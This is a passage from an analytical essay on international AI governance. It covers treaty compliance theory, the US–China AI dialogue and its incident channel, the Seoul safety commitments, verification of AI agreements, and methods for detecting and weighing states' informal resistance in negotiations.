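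George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They accepted that states mostly comply with treaties, but argued that states tend to write treaties they can easily keep, so high compliance may only show that the treaties lack depth. A deep treaty gives each member more to gain by cheating, so it needs penalties large enough to cancel that gain.

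Suppose a treaty requires AI developers to run some safety tests before releasing a model. The leading developers already do, so every party would comply on the first day and nothing would change. If the treaty also required a six-month pause after a failed test, a country that ignored the rule could gain half a year on its rivals, and better training for its regulators would not remove that temptation.

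The two explanations predict different responses to help. A government that misses a report because it has no expert should start reporting once somebody pays for one, while a government with something to hide will find another excuse. The Biological Weapons Convention has probably had both kinds of member. Many of the missing reports were from small states with few laboratories and officials, but neither ambiguity nor incapacity can explain the Soviet programme.

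Chayes and Chayes' argument about ambiguity is the weakest part of their case when applied to AI. Diplomats often choose a vague word because a clear one would bind them, as the drafting in Geneva and Strasbourg showed, so a government may have asked for the vagueness that later excuses it.

### Institutions designed to be empty

Radoslav Dimitrov, a political scientist who has attended many environmental negotiations, argues in *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020) that governments deliberately create some institutions without any power to make or carry out policy. Such a body can hide the failure of talks by giving the public an impression of progress, and it can relieve pressure for real rules.

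His cases include the Copenhagen Accord on climate change and the UN Forum on Forests, which governments set up in 2000 after years of failing to agree on a forest treaty. He thinks such an institution can be worse than having no institution at all.

Sincere governments also create weak institutions when they need everyone's consent, and some of these gain powers later, so an institution's weak mandate is not enough to show that governments meant it to be ineffective. Better evidence would be that governments removed proposed stronger powers because they did not want the institution to act. The drafting history of the UN's Global Dialogue partly fits this description, since states dropped the plan for a negotiated declaration. But nobody has shown why they dropped it, and the scientific panel they created alongside the Dialogue has produced a substantial report.

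### The US–China dialogue and its two names

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 for what the two governments called their first intergovernmental talks on AI. No second round took place before President Biden left office.

The current AI dialogue between China and the United States came out of trade talks held in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that the two sides put it under their existing trade consultation mechanism, led by Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and had held a first session before China's commerce ministry announced it. Bessent wanted the two governments to agree on the main risks. He named AI agents that escape control and dangerous non-state groups, as now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports.

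After Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese government's release called it the "China-U.S. AI dialogue" (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*).

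The difference between the two names has no known practical effect. In both accounts, the governments would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November and open a channel for incidents. But Washington announced an agreed term that Beijing's own release didn't use, which suggests a small risk in agreements without a joint text.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That wording could cover a great deal or almost nothing, so a government that learned of a serious failure at one of its own companies could decide it was a commercial matter and keep quiet without breaking any known rule.

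On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account so far of the dialogue's purpose. The Straits Times reports that he said it should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two countries' systems. He also expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Sharing testing methods could be valuable, but neither government would have to test a model or hold one back.

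Officials set the next session for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

### The Shenzhen understanding on military AI

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed on human control of military AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI at a press conference, again without details.

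Bessent described the understanding in two different ways in the same interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved.

- On the broad reading, the understanding could affect weapons that both countries already have. Some ships' defences can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly.
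- On the narrow reading, it would change very little. Neither country is known to plan on letting software start a war, and a general who orders an attack is "involved" even if drones then choose every target.

If the narrow reading is right, the two countries can comply without doing anything, which is the situation Downs, Rocke and Barsoom warned about. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. A human would still be involved, but only to approve what the machine suggested.

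The Chinese account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions in that passage. Xi may have said more in private, or Bessent may have turned a broad remark into a specific agreement. Outsiders can't tell without a text. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

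The two governments can put such things in writing when they want to. On the same day in Shenzhen, the leaders of China, Russia and the United States issued a declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). That wording was easy to agree on, since Reagan and Gorbachev had used it in 1985. A closer comparison is November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that point in their written accounts. The Shenzhen understanding covers more kinds of military decision but is weaker in form.

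### First step or substitute?

The Cold War offers some support for seeing the dialogue as a first step. Several commentators have compared the incident channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The two governments agreed on it in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests less than two months later. However, the hotline agreement was in writing and specified the cable's route. Little of the credit for the treaty belongs to the hotline, because the treaty also followed years of negotiation on testing.

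More recent experience is less encouraging. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Governments may therefore leave a channel unused when it is needed, or withdraw from a dialogue to punish the other side over an unrelated dispute. The AI dialogue passed one modest test when the Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its chip rules and two Chinese ministries objected.

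American officials have given reason to suspect that the dialogue with China is a substitute for stronger promises. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Stan reports that Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Kratsios seems to see the dialogue as a limit on cooperation rather than its beginning. But he was rejecting global rules, so the two countries could still make stronger promises to each other.

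When a journalist asked whether the dialogue with the United States was an adequate framework for governing AI worldwide, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the UN the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China risks little by saying this while the United States opposes any strong role for the UN.

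The dialogue is only two months old, so it is too early to judge whether it is a first step or a substitute for action. A joint definition of an incident, a named office on each side or a practice alert would be good evidence of a first step, and none of these would require either country to slow its AI industry. If the governments meet for a year without producing any of them, the case that the dialogue is a substitute will be much stronger.

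### What became of the Seoul promises

There has been more time to carry out the promises made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and outsiders have reviewed the companies' progress in some detail. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks for severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025, and four more joined them later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve of the twenty as having published a policy. At least one of the twelve, Elon Musk's xAI, was late. It had only a draft ready for Paris, missed its own deadline in May and published the finished version in August.

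Stelling and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so unsolved technical problems do not fully explain the low scores. Almost none of the companies specified the level of capability at which they would pause development. Without that threshold, it is hard to tell when a company's Seoul promise to stop work on a model would apply.

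These scores depend on the criteria used, and SaferAI, the organization that produced them, campaigns for stricter risk management. The scores also rate only companies' written frameworks, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its framework suggests.

Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it is to establish a breach. Google made the model available in March 2025 but didn't publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promise to be public about testing. Google said that it was honouring its commitments. Both positions were defensible because the promise set no deadline for publication. Ambiguity, in Chayes and Chayes' sense, explains this dispute better than incapacity does, since Google had the resources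 to publish a report at release.

Government ministers also promised in Seoul to develop proposals on the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, for discussion before Paris. The Paris declaration contained no such thresholds, so companies were still largely deciding for themselves how much risk was too much. No review has scored the governments as Stelling and colleagues scored the companies, perhaps because the ministers promised little that anyone could measure.

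### The network of AI safety institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the network of government testing institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The word "safety" has since been disappearing from the names of the network and its institutes. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

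The network continued its work despite the new names. Members had run three joint testing exercises by mid-2025, the last on AI agents. In these exercises, several institutes tested the same model and compared their methods, which helped them find out why competent teams could get different results. The United States remained a member after its government turned against global governance of AI.

The network thus has a good record of keeping its commitments, which were mainly to share methods. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would point out that such commitments are easy to keep. The network produces technical work that any future inspection system would need, so it isn't an empty institution in Dimitrov's sense. But a government could cite its membership as proof that it takes dangerous models seriously while placing no restrictions on its companies.

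### Which promises outsiders can check

Promises about paperwork are the easiest to check, and promises about restraint the hardest.

| Promise | How to check it today | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ratify the Council of Europe's convention | Public treaty register | Whether the state will apply it |
| Publish a company safety framework | Read the company's website | Whether staff follow it |
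| Test a model before release | Published results, or tests by a government institute | What the company left out |
| Stop work on a model that is too dangerous | Leaks, whistleblowers or an auditor with inside access | Most of what matters |
| Report AI incidents to the other government | Only the two governments can see | Incidents that neither side reports |
| Keep humans involved in military decisions | No agreed method | Whether the human has time to disagree |

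A promise that drones will wait for a person's approval may never be easy to verify. A drone that waits looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and an army could switch between the two with a software update.

Limits on training large models are more promising, because training needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a compressed record of the model they are working on. The developer would keep a full account of the training, and inspectors would check it against the records from a sample of chips. Governments would also track chip sales to stop anyone training a model on undeclared machines.

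Shavit's scheme needs secure features that ordinary chips lacked when he proposed it, and inspectors would still have to protect the developer's secrets. No government has adopted such a scheme for an international agreement. Satellite images can already reveal the largest data centres, but not what is running inside them.

### How checking changes the incentive to sign

An example with invented numbers shows what checking compliance could achieve. A state gains goodwill worth 4 by joining an agreement and gets 0 if it stays out. A member that does nothing avoids the burden of complying but loses 10 if other members expose it.

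| State's cost of complying | Best choice if the chance of exposure is 10% | Best choice if the chance of exposure is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sign and do little (worth 3) | Sign and comply (worth 1) |
| 6 | Sign and do little (worth 3) | Stay out (worth 0) |

Without serious checking, both states sign the agreement but don't carry it out. Once the chance of exposure passes 30%, the first state does better by complying. The second state leaves once the chance passes 40%, because it loses 6 by complying and gains only 4 in goodwill. Verification would therefore leave the agreement with fewer members, but more of them would comply. Verification also gives the second state a good reason to oppose inspections during drafting, before anyone can see that it would not have complied.

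However, exposure deters states only if they lose enough from it. If a state loses only 2 by being caught, both states sign and do little even when exposure is certain. Public reports alone may not change much when most members are failing to comply, because no single government stands out. A false report can also hide a failure until an inspector checks it.

Organisers could instead make membership more valuable, for example by giving members access to advanced chips. If joining is worth 8, the second state gains 2 by complying, but with a 50% chance of exposure it gains 3 by signing and doing little. If it would also lose the chips, worth 4, when exposed, its gain from doing little falls to 1, so it complies. Benefits should depend on passing the checks, because unconditional benefits attract states that join in name only. Where a state truly lacks the capacity to comply, technical help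 also encourages compliance by making it easier.

The history of arms control gives some support to the case for inspections. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991 and let each other's inspectors watch. Those inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The end of inspections left the two sides with fewer ways to settle the accusation, though it may not have caused the breakdown. Inspecting AI would be harder, because a copied model is easier to hide than a missile.

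## How resistance is detected and its effect assessed

A government that wants an AI agreement to fail can behave in the same way as one that is merely worried about its details. Both ask for more time, propose softer wording and say that they support the goal. An observer therefore has to estimate how much more likely this behavior is from a resisting state than from a sincere one. The observer must also assess separately whether the behavior changed the outcome, since a state can try hard to resist and achieve very little. Most research on detecting resistance comes from climate talks, and the best AI material comes from the negotiations on autonomous weapons.

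### What two observations can establish

In an invented example, there are 1,000 cases in which a state has joined talks on testing AI models. The state is resisting in 300 of them and is sincere but cautious in the other 700, so an observer who knows nothing else should put the chance of resistance at 30%.

Suppose 80% of resisters (240 of 300) and 50% of sincere states (350 of 700) would ask for more time. Of the 590 states that ask, 240 are resisters, so a request raises the chance that a state is resisting from 30% to 41%. The request is weak evidence of resistance because sincere states make it so often.

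The other delegations then address the state's stated concern, perhaps by adding a clause to protect model weights, but the state keeps objecting. If 60% of the remaining resisters (144 cases) but only 10% of the remaining sincere states (35 cases) would keep objecting, the chance that the state is resisting rises to 80%. If the state had dropped its objection, the chance would have fallen to 23%.

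The result depends heavily on how suspicious the observer was at the start.

| Chance of resistance at the start | After the request for time | After the continued objection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 52% |
| 30% | 41% | 80% |
| 50% | 62% | 91% |

Two governments can reason correctly from the same facts and still disagree about whether a state is resisting. An ally that initially puts the chance at 10% ends up almost undecided, while a rival that starts at 50% ends up nearly sure. Ideally the starting estimate would come from a record of how often states resist in comparable talks, but nobody seems to have compiled one for AI.

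The other weak point is the 10% figure for sincere states. A sincere government that needed extra time may be divided at home, and a divided government is more likely to raise new objections. If 25% of such states would keep objecting, the final chance is 62% instead of 80%.

### Evidence that separates resisters from cautious states

Lists of tactics are not much help in telling obstruction from honest negotiation. CSSN's *Climate Obstruction in the UNFCCC* (2025), a briefing from a network of climate social scientists, describes 14 ways to obstruct the UN climate talks. One of them covers both insisting on a faultless policy and settling for what seems politically feasible, and many honest negotiators do one or the other. The list is useful for deciding where to look, but CSSN warns that conduct that looks like legitimate progress in one context may look like obstruction in another.

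An objection that changes once others have answered it is better evidence of resistance. But to test for this, others must first answer the objection, which means making a concession to a state that may not be sincere. A version of the test that concedes less is to ask the state to write down a text it would accept. The test also fails if the text changes in other ways at the same time, as the A Coruña document did before China declined to endorse it.

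A government's private positions are the most revealing evidence of resistance and the hardest to get. A government that is resisting an agreement will accept less in private than it says in public, while one that is bargaining hard will accept more. A gap between the two positions doesn't prove resistance by itself, because every negotiator hides a fallback position.

A state's conduct in other forums can help reveal resistance because some excuses apply to only one meeting. A government that objects to a clause on AI testing because it is poorly drafted should not object to a well-drafted clause elsewhere. Consistent opposition is stronger evidence of a settled aim than of bad faith, however, because a state may oppose the same idea everywhere out of conviction.

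Offers of help can distinguish states that are resisting from states that lack capacity, as they could with the missing reports on biological weapons. *Obstruction in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* (De Pryck, Viola and colleagues, 2025) describes how delegations from poorer countries struggle to attend parallel meetings and lose experience as staff move on. Late replies from these countries are therefore weak evidence of resistance. A country that refuses a legal adviser paid for by another government is less believable when it blames a lack of capacity, though an honest government might also worry about having a foreign adviser inside a ministry.

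Coordination can be mistaken for resistance. Several delegations that raise the same objection within an hour have probably planned it, but De Pryck and colleagues note that many countries form coalitions to make up for their small delegations. A coalition's position may also differ from what its members want. *National interests and coalition positions* (Castro 2020) studies the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a climate group that includes emerging economies, oil-dependent states and poor states, and treats its positions as compromises among them. An observer who attributes the group's most extreme position to every member will wrongly accuse some of them.

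### Tracing Russia's objections to observers

Process tracing is a common method for choosing between explanations of a single case. The researcher writes down what each explanation predicts at every step, then compares the predictions with the sequence of events.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such tests by their strength. An explanation must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing proves little. For instance, a government that stalled on purpose must have known that its request would cause delay. Passing a "smoking gun" test, such as finding a leaked instruction to keep the talks going until spring, can nearly prove an explanation, but failing it weakens the explanation only slightly.

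The dispute over observers in the autonomous weapons talks suits this method because Russia raised similar objections at meetings on other subjects. Brooks and Wohlforth give rival explanations for opposition to the United States, and Russia's objections likewise have at least three plausible motives. Russia may have wanted to delay rules on autonomous weapons, to limit what observers could say on any subject, or to keep the CCW as a whole from achieving much.

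| Event | Hold up rules on autonomous weapons | Limit observers | Weaken the whole convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: Russia objects to observers when the experts' mandate is due for renewal | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| November 2024: Russia objects again, with the mandate already settled until 2026 | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| September 2026: Russia lets the experts' report pass | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits poorly |
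| 12–13 November 2026: Russia objects at meetings on mines and explosive remnants of war | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| 16 November 2026: Russia objects at the review conference, with a new mandate due | Fits | Fits | Fits |

The 2024 meeting is the most informative case. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted observers, so they again met informally. A state that cared only about autonomous weapons had much less to gain from doing this that year. Varella adds that Russian delegates had obstructed campaign groups in other disarmament forums, which also suggests that the observers were the target.

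The September row is weaker evidence. According to a UN transcript, the expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its report by consensus, so Russia did not use its veto. But American and Russian diplomats had just spent many hours revising the report, and Russia may have let it pass because it no longer contained anything Russia objected to.

The second explanation fits every row, so the dispute over observers was probably a real disagreement about observers rather than a means of delay. It doesn't explain why Russia later refused the word "negotiate", but Russia did that openly, so there is no need to infer a hidden motive. The test is whether a state would have acted differently if it had not wanted the delay. Russia would apparently have raised its procedural objections anyway, so they probably don't count as informal resistance to an AI agreement.

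This conclusion could still be wrong. Varella writes for Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that is among the observers affected, and no Russian instructions are public. The other parties also never ran the most useful test, which was to accept Russia's terms in 2024 and see whether it then cooperated. Accepting those terms would have silenced the observers.

The table omits the 2025 annual meeting. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* records that the meeting lasted 31 minutes, in a shortened format that skipped the general debate. A budget shortage could explain this as well as a quarrel could, so the meeting's length is not evidence of Russian resistance without evidence of who wanted it short.

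Russia's record elsewhere is mixed. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) takes pride in having initiated a UN working group on cyber security, which it credits with four consensus reports and a directory of contacts for exchanging information on computer attacks. This is some evidence against the idea that Russia tries to wreck every UN negotiation on technology, but it is weak because a state has obvious reasons to help a body it proposed.

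### Depledge's diagnosis of Saudi Arabia

The best-known study of resistance by a single state is Depledge's *Striving for No* (2008), which argued that Saudi Arabia took part in the UN climate talks without wanting an agreement. This challenged the assumption that states negotiate because they want one. Depledge was well placed to judge because she had worked for the UN climate secretariat and for the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, which publishes daily reports on environmental talks.

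Several kinds of evidence support the case against Saudi Arabia, the first of which is motive. It was the world's largest exporter of fossil fuels between 1990 and 2006, according to figures in De Pryck and colleagues' chapter. Saudi delegates also argued for years that the talks should deal with oil exporters' lost income alongside help for poor countries that suffer from climate change, so progress on helping those countries became tied to progress on lost oil income.

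Persistence is another sign of resistance. CSSN's *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (2023), an update to which Depledge contributed, finds that Saudi Arabia has tried to slow climate talks since the 1990s and that its envoys are among the most active in every part of them. They contest new climate science and now also promote technology that captures carbon. A government that doubts the science has less reason to invest in carbon capture, but both arguments support the conclusion that the world can go on using oil.

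The pattern extends beyond the climate talks. World Energy Data's *Saudi Arabia is a wrecking ball in global climate talks*, a repost of a New York Times report, says diplomats had seen Saudi Arabia oppose the same language in at least five UN resolutions within a year. In one forum on helping countries cut emissions, a Saudi diplomat accused the others of bad faith and said his side would attend no more meetings that week.

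At the 2021 climate summit in Glasgow, Saudi Arabia's energy minister called Greenpeace's claims of obstruction "fabrications" and said that no source of energy should be excluded, according to VOA. Most of the evidence against his government comes from campaigners and opposing delegates, and no internal Saudi instructions are available to settle the matter. Even so, motive, persistence and conduct in several forums together make a much stronger case than any one of them would alone.

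However, Depledge's approach works best on states that take little trouble to hide what they are doing. In the New York Times report, she contrasts Saudi conduct, which she calls "blatant and brazen", with that of the United States, which usually gives legal reasons when it disagrees. Yet De Pryck and colleagues cite researchers who consider the United States the country that has done most to undermine climate action. Good legal reasons can make disagreement look sincere, and a state with skilled lawyers could use them to disguise resistance.

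Detecting resistance this way also requires a long record. Depledge could draw on independent daily reports of frequent meetings over more than a decade. Among AI negotiations, only the talks on autonomous weapons have anything similar, but the people who write the most detailed reports on those talks want a treaty.

### What drafts, speeches and votes can show

Comparing drafts shows what changed, but a researcher also needs the comments that delegations submitted between drafts to learn who asked for the changes. The expert group on autonomous weapons came close to providing this information in 2026. According to another UN transcript, its chair circulated a first version of the report on 7 July, took written comments on parts of it and then explained the main changes to delegates. A researcher with the comments and both versions could match many of the changes to the states that requested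 them.

An omission in an earlier draft is harder to interpret. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained before the group's first formal session of 2026 that the chair's text lacked previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability. A chair might cut such language to satisfy an objector, or just to shorten the text.

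Another approach is to count interventions. Alden Meyer of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, estimated that Saudi Arabia made about 40% of the objections at a climate meeting in Copenhagen in 2014. Juhasz, in *Suicidal Tendencies*, quotes him as saying that most were attempts to water down the language. His figure is a critic's informed estimate, not a count that others could repeat. A proper count would still have to weigh what each speaker said, because otherwise a veto and a speech of thanks would each count as one intervention. In the closing session of the autonomous weapons experts, for example, Türkiye spoke to thank the chair and praise the agreed elements as "a significant achievement", according to the UN transcript.

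Records also tend to be missing when they would be most useful. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* reports that the parties to the CCW negotiated their 2023 outcome document entirely in private. A researcher who measured Russian interventions from the official record would miss the ones made in those negotiations, which were the ones that mattered. Allan and Chasek note more generally that the setting of a negotiation shapes the texts it produces, and therefore any research based on them.

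UN votes are public and easy to compare. In 2017 Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten published a widely used method that places each state on a line according to how it votes. They used recurring resolutions to distinguish changes in a state's position from changes in the subjects it votes on. Voeten's *Resisting the Lonely Superpower* (2004) found a widening gap between the United States and most other countries after the Cold War. The finding cannot show whether those countries feared American power or disliked American policies, the question that divides scholars of soft balancing.

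Votes on AI have the same limitation. In December 2024, the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists China, Iran and Syria among the states that abstained, along with Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Ukraine. The last five may have abstained because they expected to need such weapons against Russia, which voted no. A scale based on this vote would give Ukraine and Iran the same score, even though their reasons may have differed.

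Computers can now analyse far more speeches than a person could read. *Leveraging Language Models for Interpretable Analysis of Narratives in a Large Corpus* (2025) had a language model judge how far countries' speeches at the UN supported the Iraq war and quote passages to justify each answer. It placed the United States and the United Kingdom in favour and France against, and linked Saudi Arabia to a third account, which welcomed the return of weapons inspectors. These results are correct, but they show only what each government wanted people to hear. The French speech could not have revealed that France would also prepare for the possibility of sending troops.

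Other projects draw on a wider range of material. Riskalab's *Climate Negotiation Dyadic Relations* uses a language model to code relations between pairs of states from the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares machine and human classification across 14 published studies, one of which used passages on climate change from UN speeches. If the machine classifications match the human ones, researchers will be able to test many more cases. But a match would not show what a state intended, because human readers can't see motives in a speech either.

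No published study appears to have applied these methods to resistance in AI negotiations. A modest but useful first project could collect every written comment on the autonomous weapons text since 2024, record whether the next draft met the state's request, and check whether the state then supported the passage or raised something new.

### Measuring the effect against a counterfactual

The effect of resistance is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so an estimate has to state its assumption about it. For example, the November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons gave states until 2028 to produce an instrument, but the length of the delay depends on what would have happened without resistance.

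| What might have happened otherwise | Delay if an instrument arrives in 2028 |
|---|---|
| A treaty by the end of 2026, the UN secretary-general's target | About two years |
| A treaty within a year, which a dozen states would have accepted | About one year |
| A treaty by 2028, which a majority wanted | None |

The first comparison is the most striking but the least realistic. As early as March 2026, the expert group's chair said that the target would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint. The third comparison has the most support. If it is right, the conference caused no delay but removed supporters' assurance that the instrument would be binding. There may still be a delay if the experts fail to finish by 2028.

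An analyst estimating the effect of resistance must also specify which states' resistance to assume absent. Only Russia is known to have insisted on the conditions for observers, so without Russia the formal meetings would probably have gone ahead. The parties might then also have reviewed how states implement the convention, which according to Anews the procedural disputes prevented. But removing Russia alone might not have produced a binding mandate, because the United States and Israel also opposed binding rules and one objection is enough to block a decision under the consensus rule. The loss of the formal meetings can therefore be traced to Russia more confidently than the lack of a binding mandate, though it mattered less.

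Counting lost provisions raises a similar problem because the result depends on the baseline. During the last night, a draft of the mandate mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions", and the final text did not. Supporters lost a provision compared with that draft but gained ground compared with the 2023 mandate, which referred only to "a set of elements of an instrument". Both comparisons are valid, but the parties had never accepted the draft, just as states had never accepted the early articles of the Council of Europe's convention. The expert group's report of September 2026 will be a better baseline for the next two years because no party blocked it. If a provision from that report is missing in 2028, someone will have removed it after every party had tolerated it.

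The effect on membership is the hardest to assess before a treaty exists, but changes in support give some indication. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025). A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 in favour of moving to negotiations. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, and the spread of drones in several wars could explain the growth. The blocking itself may also have persuaded undecided governments that patience wasn't working, in which case resistance had the opposite of its intended effect.

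Concessions can also bring in members. The Council of Europe's convention allows flexibility on private companies. This gained it four signatures if none of the countries that wanted the flexibility would have signed a stricter text, and fewer if Canada or Japan would have signed anyway. None of the four has ratified the convention, so under either assumption the flexibility has not added any members in the legal sense.

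An action that looks harmful may have done no harm on average. The shipping adjournment of October 2025 has put off adoption by two years. Suppose, with invented odds, that a vote that day had a 50% chance of passing the plan and that a defeat would have set it back by four years. The expected delay without the adjournment would then also have been two years. If the plan had been 75% likely to pass, the expected delay would have been one year, and the adjournment would have added a year.

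All of these measures miss the clauses that drafters leave out for fear of a veto, so the state whose veto they fear most may leave the least evidence of its resistance. Interviewing the drafters is probably the only way to find such clauses.

### Missing cases

People who study resistance usually start with talks that failed, which can make ordinary conduct look like a cause of failure. Suppose a state repeatedly asks for more time in 60 of 100 negotiations, and 30 of those 60 fail. Of the other 40, 20 fail. The failure rate is 50% in both groups, but a researcher who looks only at the 50 failures will find repeated requests in 30 of them (60%) and may conclude that the requests caused the failures.

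The choice of countries can be biased too. Since the 1990s the Climate Action Network, a coalition of campaign groups, has given a "Fossil of the Day" award to states it accuses of blocking progress at climate summits. In De Pryck and colleagues' list of winners from 2015 to 2023, New Zealand won at five of the eight annual summits and Saudi Arabia at four. China, by far the largest emitter today, is not named, although De Pryck and colleagues count it among the major emitters whose positions could qualify as obstructive. They explain that the network tends to pick countries it thinks will respond to pressure. This makes sense for a campaign, but anyone who used the awards as data would conclude that New Zealand obstructs more than China.

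A sound study would also look for cases where resistance seemed likely but did not occur. In *Roundtable 10-29*, by Jervis, Chan and colleagues (2019), the political scientist Steve Chan criticizes research on soft balancing for not doing this. He asks what would count as a state *not* balancing. If a Chinese veto in the Security Council is soft balancing, he asks how to classify an abstention that lets a resolution pass.

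AI diplomacy already has some cases in which a government could have objected but did not. In August 2025, four weeks before it denounced global governance of AI, the United States let the General Assembly adopt the terms of the UN's scientific panel without a vote. It also stayed in the network of testing institutes. Neither case proves goodwill, since the panel's terms had already become milder and membership in the network requires little. But a theory that explains every objection as resistance should also account for this restraint.

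### The cost of a false accusation

In the opening example, the chance of resistance reached 80%, so one in five states with the same record would be innocent. Whether to accuse such a state depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a false accusation is as harmful as letting a resister continue, an accusation makes sense when the chance of resistance is above 50%. If a false accusation is four times as harmful, the threshold is 80%, which the evidence in the example only just reaches.

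False accusations of resistance probably do harm. A government whose sincere legal objection is called sabotage has less reason to suggest a solution, and its ministers who never liked the agreement can point to the insult. Small delegations are the most likely to be falsely accused because their late replies and missed meetings look suspicious. A government that wants talks to fail may also accuse others of stalling as a tactic, which makes later genuine complaints harder to believe.

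Silence is also risky, because a resisting state that nobody challenges can repeat the same request at the next meeting. Negotiators can often avoid choosing between accusation and silence by asking for something that a sincere state could easily give, such as a proposed text, a date for the end of a study or an answer to an offer of legal help. Since asking for this doesn't accuse anyone, they can do it whether they put the chance of resistance at 41% or 80%.

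## Whether informal resistance is justified

A state that quietly resists an agreement may be justified in doing so. A small country can have sound reasons to fear a treaty that two great powers wrote, and it may also be afraid to say so. No AI treaty of that kind exists yet, so the argument has to rest on a detailed proposal, a comparison with nuclear weapons and the reasons governments have given for opposing limits.

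### The argument for weaker states

The case for quiet resistance by a weaker state has five premises:

1. An agreement led by the dominant powers may fix their lead, because it stops others from catching up.
2. Other states would bear limits that they did not write.
3. A weak state that opposes the agreement openly risks retaliation, such as losing access to chips.
4. A state may protect itself from unfair terms by the least harmful means that works.
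5. Quiet delay or dilution is the least harmful means available.

If all five are true, quiet resistance is a fair form of self-protection. The theory of soft balancing explains similar conduct but does not address whether it is justified. The argument does not apply to dominant powers, which write the rules and have little reason to fear retaliation.

Even if the first premise is true, it might not justify resistance, because the risks fall on everyone. Suppose an agreement would remove a 10% risk of human extinction, spread evenly over ten years. Each year of delay would cause an expected 500,000 deaths in a country of 50 million people. If the risk were 0.1%, the figure would be 5,000. A government could defend such a delay only if it expected much better terms or thought the agreement wouldn't work. Much of the disagreement about quiet resistance therefore depends on how large the risk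 is.

The second premise is true of much of international law, since governments often join treaties that others drafted. It becomes a serious complaint when a state cannot change the terms and would be seriously harmed by staying out.

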